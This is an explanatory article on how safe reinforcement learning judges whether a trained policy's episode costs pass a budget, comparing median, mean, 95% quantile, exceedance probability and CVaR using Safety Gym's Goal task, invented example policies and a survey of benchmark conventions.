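# Pass criteria for learned policies: median, mean and tail measures of cost

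## What does it mean for a learned policy to pass on cost?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulator or in the world and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase that reward. The result is a policy, the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts things the agent should not do. Before anyone uses the policy, somebody has to decide whether its costs are low enough. This requires a pass criterion, a rule for judging from test results whether the policy is safe. The usual method is to run the policy many times, summarize its costs as one number and compare that number with a budget. The choice of summary matters because a policy can be well under budget on one summary and far over budget on another.

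### A robot among hazards

A standard test task, called Goal, comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the set, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later rebuilt and extended it. In the Goal task, a small robot that can turn and drive earns reward for moving towards a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new random place. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for *Goal*, the first constrained level has eight hazards, and an episode (one complete run of the policy) stops after 1,000 steps. The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive straight through.

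Each step inside a hazard costs 1 and every other step costs 0. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, the episode cost is the sum

$$C = \sum_t c_t,$$

which here is simply the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends in a hazard. One long stay and a dozen brief clips can add up to the same $C$.

The budget, $d$, is 25, or 2.5% of the steps. Safety Gym sets no threshold; Ray and colleagues leave that to the human designer and chose 25 for their own experiments. They defend thresholds in general by arguing that safety requirements tend to saturate, so that below some level, reducing cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) also use a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. The number is a convention and does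 not mark the point at which physical harm begins.

Two episodes of the same policy will usually have different costs. At the start of each episode, the simulator places the robot, the goal and the hazards uniformly at random over a square, with random rotations. Ray and colleagues randomised the layouts so that an algorithm could not succeed by memorising a route. Some layouts have more hazards on the way to the goal than others. Many policies are also random, assigning probabilities to the possible actions and drawing one. The dynamics may be noisy too, so that the same action in the same state leads to different places. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model this noise by adding a random disturbance to every transition.

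Tetteh and Fleming removed the policy's randomness from their tests by always taking its average action, so the variation came from the task, whose layout changed at every reset. Strictly speaking, a policy that samples its actions is a different policy from one that takes the average action, and each has its own distribution of cost, so test results for one don't carry over to the other.

### Five ways to summarise the cost

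Let $F(x) = P(C \le x)$ be the probability that an episode's cost $C$ is at most $x$, and let $q_p = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\}$ be the smallest cost such that at least a fraction $p$ of episodes are at or below it. Suppose that under one policy, 80% of the robot's episodes cost 0, 14% cost 20 and 6% cost 100.

- The median is $q_{0.5}$, the smallest cost that at least half of the episodes do not exceed. For the invented policy it is 0.
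- The mean is $E[C] = \sum_x x\,P(C = x)$, the average cost per episode in the long run. Here it is 8.8.
- The 95% quantile, or value at risk (VaR), is $q_{0.95}$, the smallest cost that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. Here it is 100, because only 94% of episodes cost 20 or less.
- The exceedance probability is $P(C > d) = 1 - F(d)$, the probability that an episode costs more than the budget. Here it is 6%.
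- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10%, or expected shortfall, is $\frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} q_u\,du$, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Here those are the 6% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost 20, which average 68.

With a budget of 25 the median and the mean are comfortably inside, while the 95% quantile and the CVaR are far outside.

The two tail measures come from finance. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe value at risk as the smallest loss among the worst cases and expected shortfall as the average loss among them. They also warn that averaging every outcome at or above the quantile, which gives the right expected shortfall for continuous distributions, can give the wrong one when many outcomes tie, as whole-number costs often do. For the invented policy, the 90% quantile is 20, but 20% of episodes cost 20 or more, and their mean is 44,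 while the expected shortfall is 68. The integral above handles ties correctly, and their longer paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, shows that its result does not depend on which definition of a quantile is used.

Two of the five summaries give the same criterion, because the 95% quantile is at most $d$ exactly when the exceedance probability is at most 5%. Suppose $q_{0.95} \le d$. Since $F$ never decreases, $F(d) \ge F(q_{0.95}) \ge 0.95$, so at most 5% of episodes cost more than $d$. Conversely, if at most 5% of episodes cost more than $d$, then $F(d) \ge 0.95$. Since $q_{0.95}$ is defined as the smallest value at which $F$ is at least 0.95, $q_{0.95} \le d$. By the same argument, a limit on the median allows up to half of all episodes to exceed the budget.

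Engineers often call such a limit a chance constraint. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) also use the term in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, but they write the constraint with $P(C \ge d)$, which counts an episode that lands exactly on the limit as a failure. This changes nothing for continuous costs, but it lowers the robot's effective budget from 25 to 24.

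The letter α causes more confusion. In Tetteh and Fleming, as in Acerbi and Tasche, α is the size of the tail, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ averages the worst 10%. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), α is the confidence level, so the same average is written $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$. Chow and colleagues also use α as the confidence level in their formula, but they describe the result in prose as an average over the worst "α-fraction", and they use α for the cost limit in their chance constraint. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who introduced the standard method for optimising CVaR, use β for the probability level and α for an amount of loss.

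Under the first convention, the invented policy has a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 68 and fails. Under the other, the same symbol means the average of the worst 90% of episodes, which is 9.8, and the policy passes. The formula usually shows which convention is in use. The tail fraction is $\alpha$ if the factor in front of the tail average is $1/\alpha$, and $1-\alpha$ if the factor is $1/(1-\alpha)$.

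### The constrained Markov decision process

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from one mathematical model. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and the budget, and asks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

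where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation runs over everything that varies between episodes. The constraint is on the mean. The invented policy satisfies it, although 6% of its episodes cost four times the budget.

Other constraints fit the same frame. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that total cost stay under a threshold with probability 1. It lists the limit on expected cost among the most popular, because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and train on the difference, raising λ when the mean cost exceeds the limit. This method doesn't carry over directly to quantiles, because the 95% quantile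 of a sum is generally not the sum of the 95% quantiles.

Definitions of expected cost also vary. Ji and colleagues discount it, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so a discounted budget of 25 is a different limit from 25 steps in a hazard. Ray and colleagues use the plain sum. In the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming examined, training uses discounted values and evaluation uses undiscounted totals. They also point out that with neural networks the penalty method does not guarantee that even the mean constraint holds. The training algorithm tries to solve the constrained problem, and testers then have to check whether it succeeded, by whichever criterion they think right.

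### Property, estimate and decision rule

"This policy has a CVaR of 20" can describe either the policy or a test result. The policy and the task together determine a true distribution of episode costs, and the true CVaR is a property of that distribution. A tester can only estimate it. Tetteh and Fleming do this by running 100 episodes and averaging the ten largest costs; another 100 episodes would give a somewhat different figure. A decision rule then determines whether the policy passes. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" when the estimate is at most 25.

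That rule can pass a policy it should fail. Suppose a policy costs 0 in 97% of episodes and 100 in the other 3%. Its true CVaR at 10% is 30, which is over the budget. In a test of 100 independent episodes, the estimated CVaR is 10 times the number of episodes that cost 100, provided there are no more than ten. The policy therefore passes if there are two or fewer, which has a binomial probability of 42%. The false-acceptance rate, δ, is the largest such probability over all policies that fail the criterion, so it is at least 42% for this rule. Tetteh and Fleming don't state an error rate. This hardly matters for the navigation policies they reject, whose estimated tail costs are several times the budget, but it matters more for the locomotion policies they call safe.

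A certificate is a statement, based on test data, that a policy meets a criterion. Under stated assumptions, the statement is wrong with probability at most δ. If δ is small, the tester must require more than an estimate below the budget, typically a confidence bound below it.

δ and the exceedance probability are different quantities, though both are small percentages attached to the word "safe". Suppose a certificate puts the 95% quantile of cost at 25 or less, with δ at 1%. Even if the certificate is correct, up to 5% of episodes may exceed 25. The 1% bounds the chance that an unlucky test produces a wrong certificate. Similarly, Vignola and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability while it learns, but "safe" there means that the expected cost stays within budget, and individual episodes may still exceed it.

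Testing a policy on more episodes makes the estimate of its mean cost more precise but doesn't reduce how much the cost varies between episodes. The invented policy with a mean of 8.8 has a standard deviation of about 24 between episodes, however many are run. The standard error of its estimated mean falls from 2.4 after 100 episodes to 0.24 after 10,000. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, make this point about their own measures of variability, noting that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about a parameter and so is the wrong tool for describing how widely outcomes vary.

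### Episodes and training seeds

The same algorithm yields different policies when it is trained from different random starting points, called seeds, and each policy has its own distribution of episode costs. Chan and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of risk separately. They apply CVaR to the final performance of many training runs to measure how badly the worst runs turn out, and they also apply it to repeated episodes of one fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) likewise separates variation across training runs from the risk in repeated episodes of each trained policy.

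Combining the two can produce a figure that matches no actual policy. If one seed yields a policy that always costs 0 and another yields a policy that always costs 50, their CVaRs are 0 and 50. The average, 25, is just within budget, even though the second policy exceeds the budget in every episode. Pooling the episodes before computing CVaR gives 50, because the worst 10% all come from the second policy, even though the first is harmless.

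Published results often rest on few seeds. Ray and colleagues used three per environment. Tetteh and Fleming compute each statistic within a run and then average over one to four runs. They report a mean cost of 19 for one algorithm on the Goal task, but because this is an average over three runs, readers can't tell whether all three policies had a mean cost under 25. Comparing training algorithms requires many seeds, whereas someone about to release a particular policy needs many episodes of that policy.

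## Which failures does each criterion let through?

A bad policy can pass by chance because the tester saw too few episodes, or because the criterion permits the way it fails. To isolate the second cause, suppose the tester knows the whole distribution of episode costs. As in the Goal task, the budget is 25 and no episode can cost more than 1,000.

### Five policies

The table shows five invented policies and their score on each summary. Figures in bold fail. The share of episodes over budget fails if it is more than 5%. CVaR appears twice, for the worst 10% and the worst 1% of episodes.

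| Policy | Episode costs | Median | Mean | 95% quantile | Share over budget | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 always | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 0 | 10 | **100** | **10%** | **100** | **100** |
| C | 0 in 99%, 1,000 in 1% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1% | **100** | **1,000** |
| D | 0 in 40%, 30 in 60% | **30** | 18 | **30** | **60%** | **30** | **30** |
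| E | 0 in 90%, 300 in 10% | 0 | **30** | **300** | **10%** | **300** | **300** |

Most of the entries can be read directly from the costs, but C's CVaR at 10% has to be calculated. It is the average cost of the worst tenth of C's episodes, which consists of the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 9% that cost nothing, so it equals 100.

Under policy B, an example from Tetteh and Fleming, one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Policy C has the same median, mean and CVaR at 10%, but under C the robot never touches a hazard in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends the entire remaining episode inside a hazard.

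The 95% quantile separates B from C, but it passes C. C's bad episodes make up less than 5% of the total, so the quantile is 0 whether they cost 30 or 1,000. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) describes the same problem in finance, where "naked" options carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss that a quantile may not reflect. CVaR at 1% ranks the two policies in the opposite order, at 100 for B and 1,000 for C.

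D and E show that neither the median nor the mean is the stricter criterion. D fails on the median because it goes over budget in most episodes, but it passes on the mean because it goes over by only 5 and its zero-cost episodes bring the mean down to 18. E passes on the median because it has zero cost in nine episodes out of ten, but it fails on the mean because the cost of the tenth raises the mean to 30.

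The criteria can also disagree about which of two policies is safer. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car with two routes to its goal. The first route has a lower average cost but a longer tail, so it is more likely to cost more than 10, which they assume is catastrophic. The criteria disagree in the same way about policies A and C, two of the five considered here. A never exceeds the budget and passes every criterion, but it spends 20,000 steps in hazards over 1,000 episodes, compared with about 10,000 for C.

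### What one summary implies about another

Although the criteria disagree, they are not independent. Episode costs are never negative, and this is enough to link them.

The basic link is Markov's inequality. For any positive amount $a$, an episode that costs at least $a$ contributes at least $a$ to the average, and every other episode contributes at least 0. Hence $a \cdot P(C \ge a) \le E[C]$, or

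$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{E[C]}{a}.$$

If the mean cost is 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. This bound is nearly useless just above the budget of 25. Costs in the Goal task are whole numbers, so an episode that goes over budget costs at least 26, and up to 25/26 of episodes (96%) could go over budget while the mean stays at 25.

The median is at most twice the mean. At least half of all episodes cost the median $m$ or more, so $m/2 \le E[C]$ by Markov's inequality. A policy that passes on the mean can therefore have a median of up to 50. By the same argument, its 95% quantile can be at most 20 times the mean, or 500. A low median does not limit the mean, since a policy that costs 0 in half of its episodes and 1,000 in the other half has a median of 0 and a mean of 500.

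Three more relations concern CVaR. They hold because CVaR averages only the top fraction α of the quantiles $q_u$, whereas the mean averages all of them, $E[C] = \int_0^1 q_u\,du$.

- CVaR is at least the matching quantile, $q_{1-\alpha}$, because $q_u$ never falls as $u$ rises and so every value in the tail is at least $q_{1-\alpha}$.
- CVaR is at least the mean, because the average of the largest values is at least the average of all of them.
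- CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, because α times CVaR is the integral over the tail alone, which cannot exceed the integral over everything when no cost is negative.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove the upper limit in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* and show that it is exact for a policy that incurs no cost outside the worst α of its episodes. B, C and E are all such policies, so the CVaR at 10% of each is ten times its mean, which is why B and C tie. For any policy that incurs cost in at most 10% of episodes, a limit of 25 on CVaR at 10% is equivalent to a limit of 2.5 on the mean. This is much tighter, but it still doesn't distinguish many moderate failures from a few enormous ones.

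Because CVaR is at least as large as the matching quantile, a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on that quantile. Jung and colleagues make this point, as does *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). CVaR at 10% matches the 90% quantile, and neither it nor the 95% quantile is always the stricter criterion. C passes on the 95% quantile and fails on CVaR at 10%. A policy that costs 0 in 94% of episodes and 40 in the other 6% passes on CVaR at 10%, which is 24, and fails on the 95% quantile, which is 40. A tester who wants a CVaR limit that guarantees the 95% quantile has to use CVaR at 5%.

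In the worst case, a policy can pass on CVaR at 10% with 9.6% of its episodes over budget, each costing 26, but this requires an unusual cost distribution. Keswani and colleagues show that if costs above the 90% quantile have an exponential tail, the share over budget is at most $0.1/e$, or 3.7%, and that it is lower for the heavier tails they consider. In such tails, most episodes cost less than the tail's average and a few cost much more, so when the average is within budget, most of the tail's episodes are too.

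### Using a lower mean limit to control the tail

Because the mean bounds both tail measures, a tester can guarantee a tail criterion by setting a low enough limit on the mean. A mean of at most 2.5 guarantees a CVaR at 10% of at most 25. A mean of at most 1.3 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes cost 26 or more.

Wachi and colleagues describe a version of this method for policies that should avoid unsafe states altogether. The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so limiting that expected number also limits the probability.

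The disadvantage of the lower limit is that it rejects policies with acceptable tails. Policy A never exceeds the budget, but its mean of 20 is far above both 2.5 and 1.3. A robot that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and stays for 100 steps each time meets the requirement that at most 5% of episodes include any hazard. However, its mean is 1, so it fails the mean limit of 0.05 that the method needs to guarantee that requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but that the two are not equivalent.

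Knowing the variance as well as the mean can help. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which for a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and any positive $\lambda$ states that

$$P(C \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

For a steady policy with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 2, Cantelli's inequality shows that at most 3.8% of episodes cost 25 or more, while Markov's gives a looser bound of 60%. For policy C, whose standard deviation is about 99, Cantelli's bound is 98% and Markov's is 40%, although the true figure is 1%. Tangri and Calliess show that every policy that meets the limit based on Cantelli's inequality also meets the CVaR limit at the same level, and therefore the quantile limit. The reverse does not hold. For example, policy C meets the 95% quantile limit but is far from meeting the one based on Cantelli's inequality.

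### How many catastrophes each criterion tolerates

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, and each failure costs $L$, which is more than the budget. A criterion permits the largest $p$ when every other episode costs nothing, because any cost there would use up part of the budget.

Whatever the value of $L$, the median is 0 if $p$ is at most one half, and the 95% quantile is 0 if $p$ is at most 5%. The mean is $pL$, so it stays within budget if $p \le 25/L$. CVaR at 10% is $pL/0.1$ if $p$ is at most 10%, and $L$ if $p$ is larger, so the policy passes if $p \le 2.5/L$. The table shows the resulting limits on $p$ for failures of different sizes.

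| Cost of a failure | Median | 95% quantile | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 5% | 83% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

A median limit allows up to half of episodes to reach the maximum cost of 1,000. A 95% quantile limit allows 5%, a mean limit 2.5%, and a limit on CVaR at 10% only 0.25%. The mean limit is therefore twice as strict as the 95% quantile limit on these worst episodes, although it is far more lenient on small overruns.

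In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) criticise mean limits because a policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of $L$ in the rest will pass whenever $0.05L$ is within budget. With a budget of 25, the policy passes the mean limit for any $L$ up to 500 and fails it for any larger $L$, but it passes a 95% quantile limit however large $L$ is. Replacing the mean limit with a 95% quantile limit to control the tail would double the permitted rate of the very worst episodes. Keeping both limits would avoid this, but C satisfies both.

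CVaR at 10% is ten times as strict as the mean for failures of any size, but it still permits some catastrophes. A robot that runs 400 episodes a day could pass while spending an average of one episode a day entirely inside hazards. Averaging over a smaller tail lowers the permitted rate in proportion, so CVaR at 1% permits one such episode in 4,000. Only a limit that applies to every episode with probability 1 rules them out, and this is the strictest of the limits on total cost that Wachi and colleagues list. Policy A is the only one of the five that meets it.

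All the figures for the mean and CVaR depend on the ratio of a catastrophe's cost to the budget. In the Goal task this ratio is 40 to 1, because a robot can stay in a hazard for 1,000 steps. If a collision instead ended the episode and counted as a single violation, with a cost of 1, a policy that crashed every time would pass every criterion in the table with a budget of 25. Limits on the mean and CVaR are strict on catastrophes only if the designer has given catastrophes a high cost. For a quantile limit, that cost only has to exceed the budget.

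Changing the cost can therefore have the same effect as changing the summary. Tangri and Calliess describe a standard construction that replaces each episode's cost with 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of the new cost is the probability that an episode exceeds the budget, so limiting that mean to 0.05 is equivalent to requiring the 95% quantile of the original cost to be within the budget. Under the new cost, an episode that went over budget by one step counts as much as one spent entirely in a hazard.

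## Which criteria do researchers use?

Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning judge a policy by its mean cost per episode. They adopted this criterion along with the constrained Markov decision process, and the standard benchmarks made it habitual. Stricter criteria appear mostly in papers that propose an algorithm for training policies to meet one of them.

### How mean cost became the default

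Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes in a 1999 book, and Ray and colleagues describe these processes as the de facto standard for defining which policies satisfy a constraint. However, researchers still used different tests. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared graphs of expected cost during training and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state.

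Ray and colleagues proposed three standard measurements with Safety Gym: the mean reward per episode, the mean cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Under their ranking rules, a policy whose mean cost is over budget ranks below every policy within budget, regardless of reward. Of two policies within budget after the same amount of training, one ranks higher if it has a higher mean reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Variation in cost between episodes does not affect the ranking.

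To compare algorithms across tasks, they also measure how far a policy's mean cost exceeds the budget, $\max(0, E[C] - d)$, and divide this by a reference value for the same task. They average cost over episodes before subtracting the budget, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Policy C from the previous section, which has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%, has a mean cost of 10 and therefore a violation of zero. Subtracting the budget first and then averaging $\max(0, C - d)$ would give 9.75.

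Ray and colleagues add costs up in this way because, they argue, equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. If that is true, one episode with 1,000 steps in a hazard is as bad as 1,000 episodes with one step each, and the mean is the right summary. They make this argument for the cost rate, but concede that a training run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady run is clearly preferable. The same objection applies to the mean over a finished policy's episodes.

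The Safety Gym paper cites the chance and CVaR constraints of Chow and colleagues as extensions of the same model. The software leaves the choice of constraint to the algorithm and outputs a cost at every step, from which a tester can calculate a median, mean or tail measure. The paper's experiments used the mean as a convention, which others then followed.

Safety-Gymnasium added robots, tasks and algorithms. Another benchmark, DSRL, covers offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares four benchmarks, including one for offline learning, and finds that all of them measure a trained policy's safety by its cost per episode, sometimes normalised.

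Newer offline work lets the user adjust the budget but still uses mean cost as the criterion. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues aim for a single policy that can serve any budget. They start from a kind of policy that lets the user enter a target cost at the beginning of each episode. They found that the actual mean cost could be well above or below the target, depending on the task, so their algorithm searches for suitable targets through cautious trials. Each target in effect selects a different policy, with its own distribution of costs. The method keeps the mean cost within budget with high probability.

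### Budgets, episodes and seeds

The budget of 25 spread along with the mean. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a library of several dozen safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses 25 as the target cost for a safe policy. Other researchers choose their own budgets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) scales its budgets with task difficulty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses a budget of 5 for an agent that has to cross a series of rooms.

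| Source | Budget | Safety measures for the policy | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 25 | Mean cost | Three seeds |
| Ji and colleagues (OmniSafe) | 25 | Mean and standard deviation of cost | Ten evaluation rounds over several seeds, in their reward comparison |
| Eckel and colleagues | 5 | Mean cost and CVaR at 50% | 100 episodes for each of three seeds |
| Li and colleagues | 5, 20, 35 or 40 in robot tasks | Mean cost | Five seeds |
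| Girstl and colleagues | 5 | Mean cost and number of successful episodes within budget | Interquartile mean of ten seeds |

The same budget can be strict in one task and lenient in another, depending on how long episodes last. In the small navigation task that Eckel and colleagues designed, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so a budget of 5 allows violations in 10% of the steps in a full-length episode. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows violations in 2.5% of steps. The number of episodes also matters. If a policy fails in one of every 100 episodes on average, the chance of seeing no failure is about 90% in 10 episodes and 37% in 100.

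A standard deviation gives some information about bad outcomes, but doesn't identify which policies produced them. In OmniSafe's results for a car-like robot on the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, has a mean cost of 21.72, which is within the budget of 25, and a standard deviation of 32.06. If every value averaged had also been within budget, the standard deviation could have been no more than about $\sqrt{21.72 \times (25 - 21.72)}$, or 8.4, so some values must have been over budget. A single standard deviation doesn't show whether those values were bad episodes of an otherwise good policy or came from a seed that produced a bad policy.

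### How the budget changes the verdict

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the budget changes. They normally set it at 5 for three locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body should run fast but stay below a speed limit. For three navigation tasks, they normally set it at 20 (Goal), 35 (Push, in which the robot pushes a box) and 40 (Button, in which the robot also has to avoid obstacles that move). They then repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 for every task. The table shows the rewards that PPO-Lagrangian earned when it trained on the true costs.

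| Task | Usual budget | Reward at usual budget | Reward at budget of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | none |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

A budget four times as large barely helped the locomotion policies, but in Push and Button, policies lost most of their reward under the tighter budgets. The other algorithms also did badly on those two tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform budget makes algorithms hard to tell apart, and they therefore defend larger budgets for harder tasks.

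This is a good reason when the aim is to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show that the resulting policies are safe. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on Button was 38, which passes with a budget of 40 and fails with a budget of 25, but the robot hits the same number of obstacles either way. A higher budget for a harder task means accepting more collisions because they are harder to avoid. That may be reasonable if the task is valuable enough, but it is a different idea from the saturation argument Ray and colleagues use to justify thresholds.

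Small differences in cost also matter when the budget is a strict cutoff. At the usual budgets, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 20.70 on Goal, 36.17 on Push and 5.03 on Humanoid, each slightly over the limit, so by a strict reading of the rule it failed three of the six tasks. Li and colleagues still treat this algorithm as their standard for satisfying the constraints, which is sensible given the variation between seeds.

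### Where medians appear

None of the benchmarks and papers discussed so far passes or fails a policy on its median episode cost, though someone may use such a rule, perhaps in an unpublished release process. In documented cases, researchers use medians and similar averages to combine the results of several training runs, so that one unusual seed doesn't dominate a comparison between algorithms.

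Girstl and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is a compromise between the median and the mean, and they choose it because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. With ten seeds, the two worst runs have no effect on the result, even if both produced policies that spend every episode in a hazard.

A median over seeds also does not reflect the bad episodes of any one policy. Suppose that ten seeds all produce policy C. Each policy has a mean cost of 10, so the median and interquartile mean of the ten means are both 10, well within a budget of 25. Yet each policy spends 1% of its episodes entirely inside hazards. These rare episodes don't show up in the median because the researcher has already averaged them with the others to calculate each mean. Taking the median of the policies' CVaRs at 10%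 instead would give 100.

Girstl and colleagues also propose the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and stays within budget. They recommend it partly because it discards extreme outliers that would distort an estimate of the mean. This is an advantage when comparing how fast algorithms learn, but those outliers may be the failures that matter most when judging safety. The count also doesn't distinguish an episode that exceeds the budget by one step from one that exceeds it by 900, since it excludes both.

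The measure can still show problems that the mean hides. In the hardest version of the task, with three rooms, the proposed algorithm kept its mean cost under the budget of 5, but only a little over 30% of its episodes reached the goal within budget. In the others, the agent failed to reach the goal, went over budget or did both. A safety test would need to count failures to reach the goal separately from budget overruns, since an agent that never moves fails the task but does no harm.

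### Less common criteria

Several groups limit the probability of a bad episode. Some limit the probability that cost exceeds a set threshold (the exceedance probability), which is equivalent to limiting a quantile of cost. Others use a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. Wachi and colleagues trace interest in this constraint largely to control theory. They note that problems with a joint chance constraint are hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate it or make strong assumptions, such as known, linear dynamics.

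Almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability 1, can limit the total cost of an episode or the cost of every step. Under a limit on every step, the agent can't make up for a dangerous moment by being careful afterwards. Wachi and colleagues list planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses for such limits. The limit can also change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

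A paper may use one criterion for training and another for reporting results. OmniSafe includes Sauté RL, a method designed to keep the total cost within budget almost surely, but Ji and colleagues report its results as means and standard deviations, as they do for the other methods. On one button-pressing task, the PPO version had a mean cost of 51.88, about twice the budget. Some episodes must therefore have exceeded the budget, so training with an almost-sure constraint did not produce a policy that met it.

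Other algorithms in the library have costs of exactly 25.00 because they end the episode when the cost exceeds the limit. In a simulator, ending early only reduces the reward. A real robot would need a safe way to stop, and a car on a motorway may not have one.

Some researchers limit the size of overruns as well as their frequency. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, consider limits on expected cost, exceedance probability, CVaR and worst-case cost within one framework. What they call a CVaR constraint, however, is a limit on the expected excess,

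$$E[\max(0, C - d)] \le \beta,$$

where β is the average overrun that the designer will accept, counting episodes within budget as zero. This differs from the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. The two are related, because no episode costs more than the budget plus its own excess. Averaging over the worst 10% gives a CVaR of at most $d + 10\beta$. With a budget of 25 and β at 1, the CVaR at 10% can therefore be as high as 35. Readers who see "CVaR" in a paper have to check for this substitution as well as for the meaning of α.

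An example in the same paper helps explain why stricter criteria are less popular. An agent chooses between three routes, with a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes cost 5 and earn a reward of 8, and the third costs 3 and earns 3. If every episode has to stay within the limit, the agent must always take the third route and earns 3. If only the mean cost has to stay within the limit, the agent can take a route that costs 5 half of the time, for a mean cost of 4 and a mean reward of 5.5. A 5% limit on the exceedance probability and a limit of 4 on CVaR at 10% both allow a mean reward of 3.25. An algorithm that meets one of the stricter limits will look worse in a table that shows only mean reward and mean cost.

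The total cost of an episode also hides whether the violations came together or far apart. Eckel and colleagues consider long violations more harmful than occasional brief ones and propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of costly steps and divide it by the length of the episode. They keep the largest value from each batch of training episodes and average these values over many batches:

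$$\text{EMCC} = E_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

Here $D$ is a batch, $m_\tau$ is the longest run of costly steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 25 in each of two 1,000-step episodes. In the first, it spends 25 steps in a row in a hazard, so the ratio $m_\tau / l_\tau$ is 0.025. In the second, it enters hazards 25 separate times for one step each, so the ratio is 0.001.

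Eckel and colleagues use EMCC to study how safely an algorithm explores while it learns. They calculate it separately for each third of training and also apply CVaR to it to focus on the worst batches. For finished policies, they instead use the mean cost, along with the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

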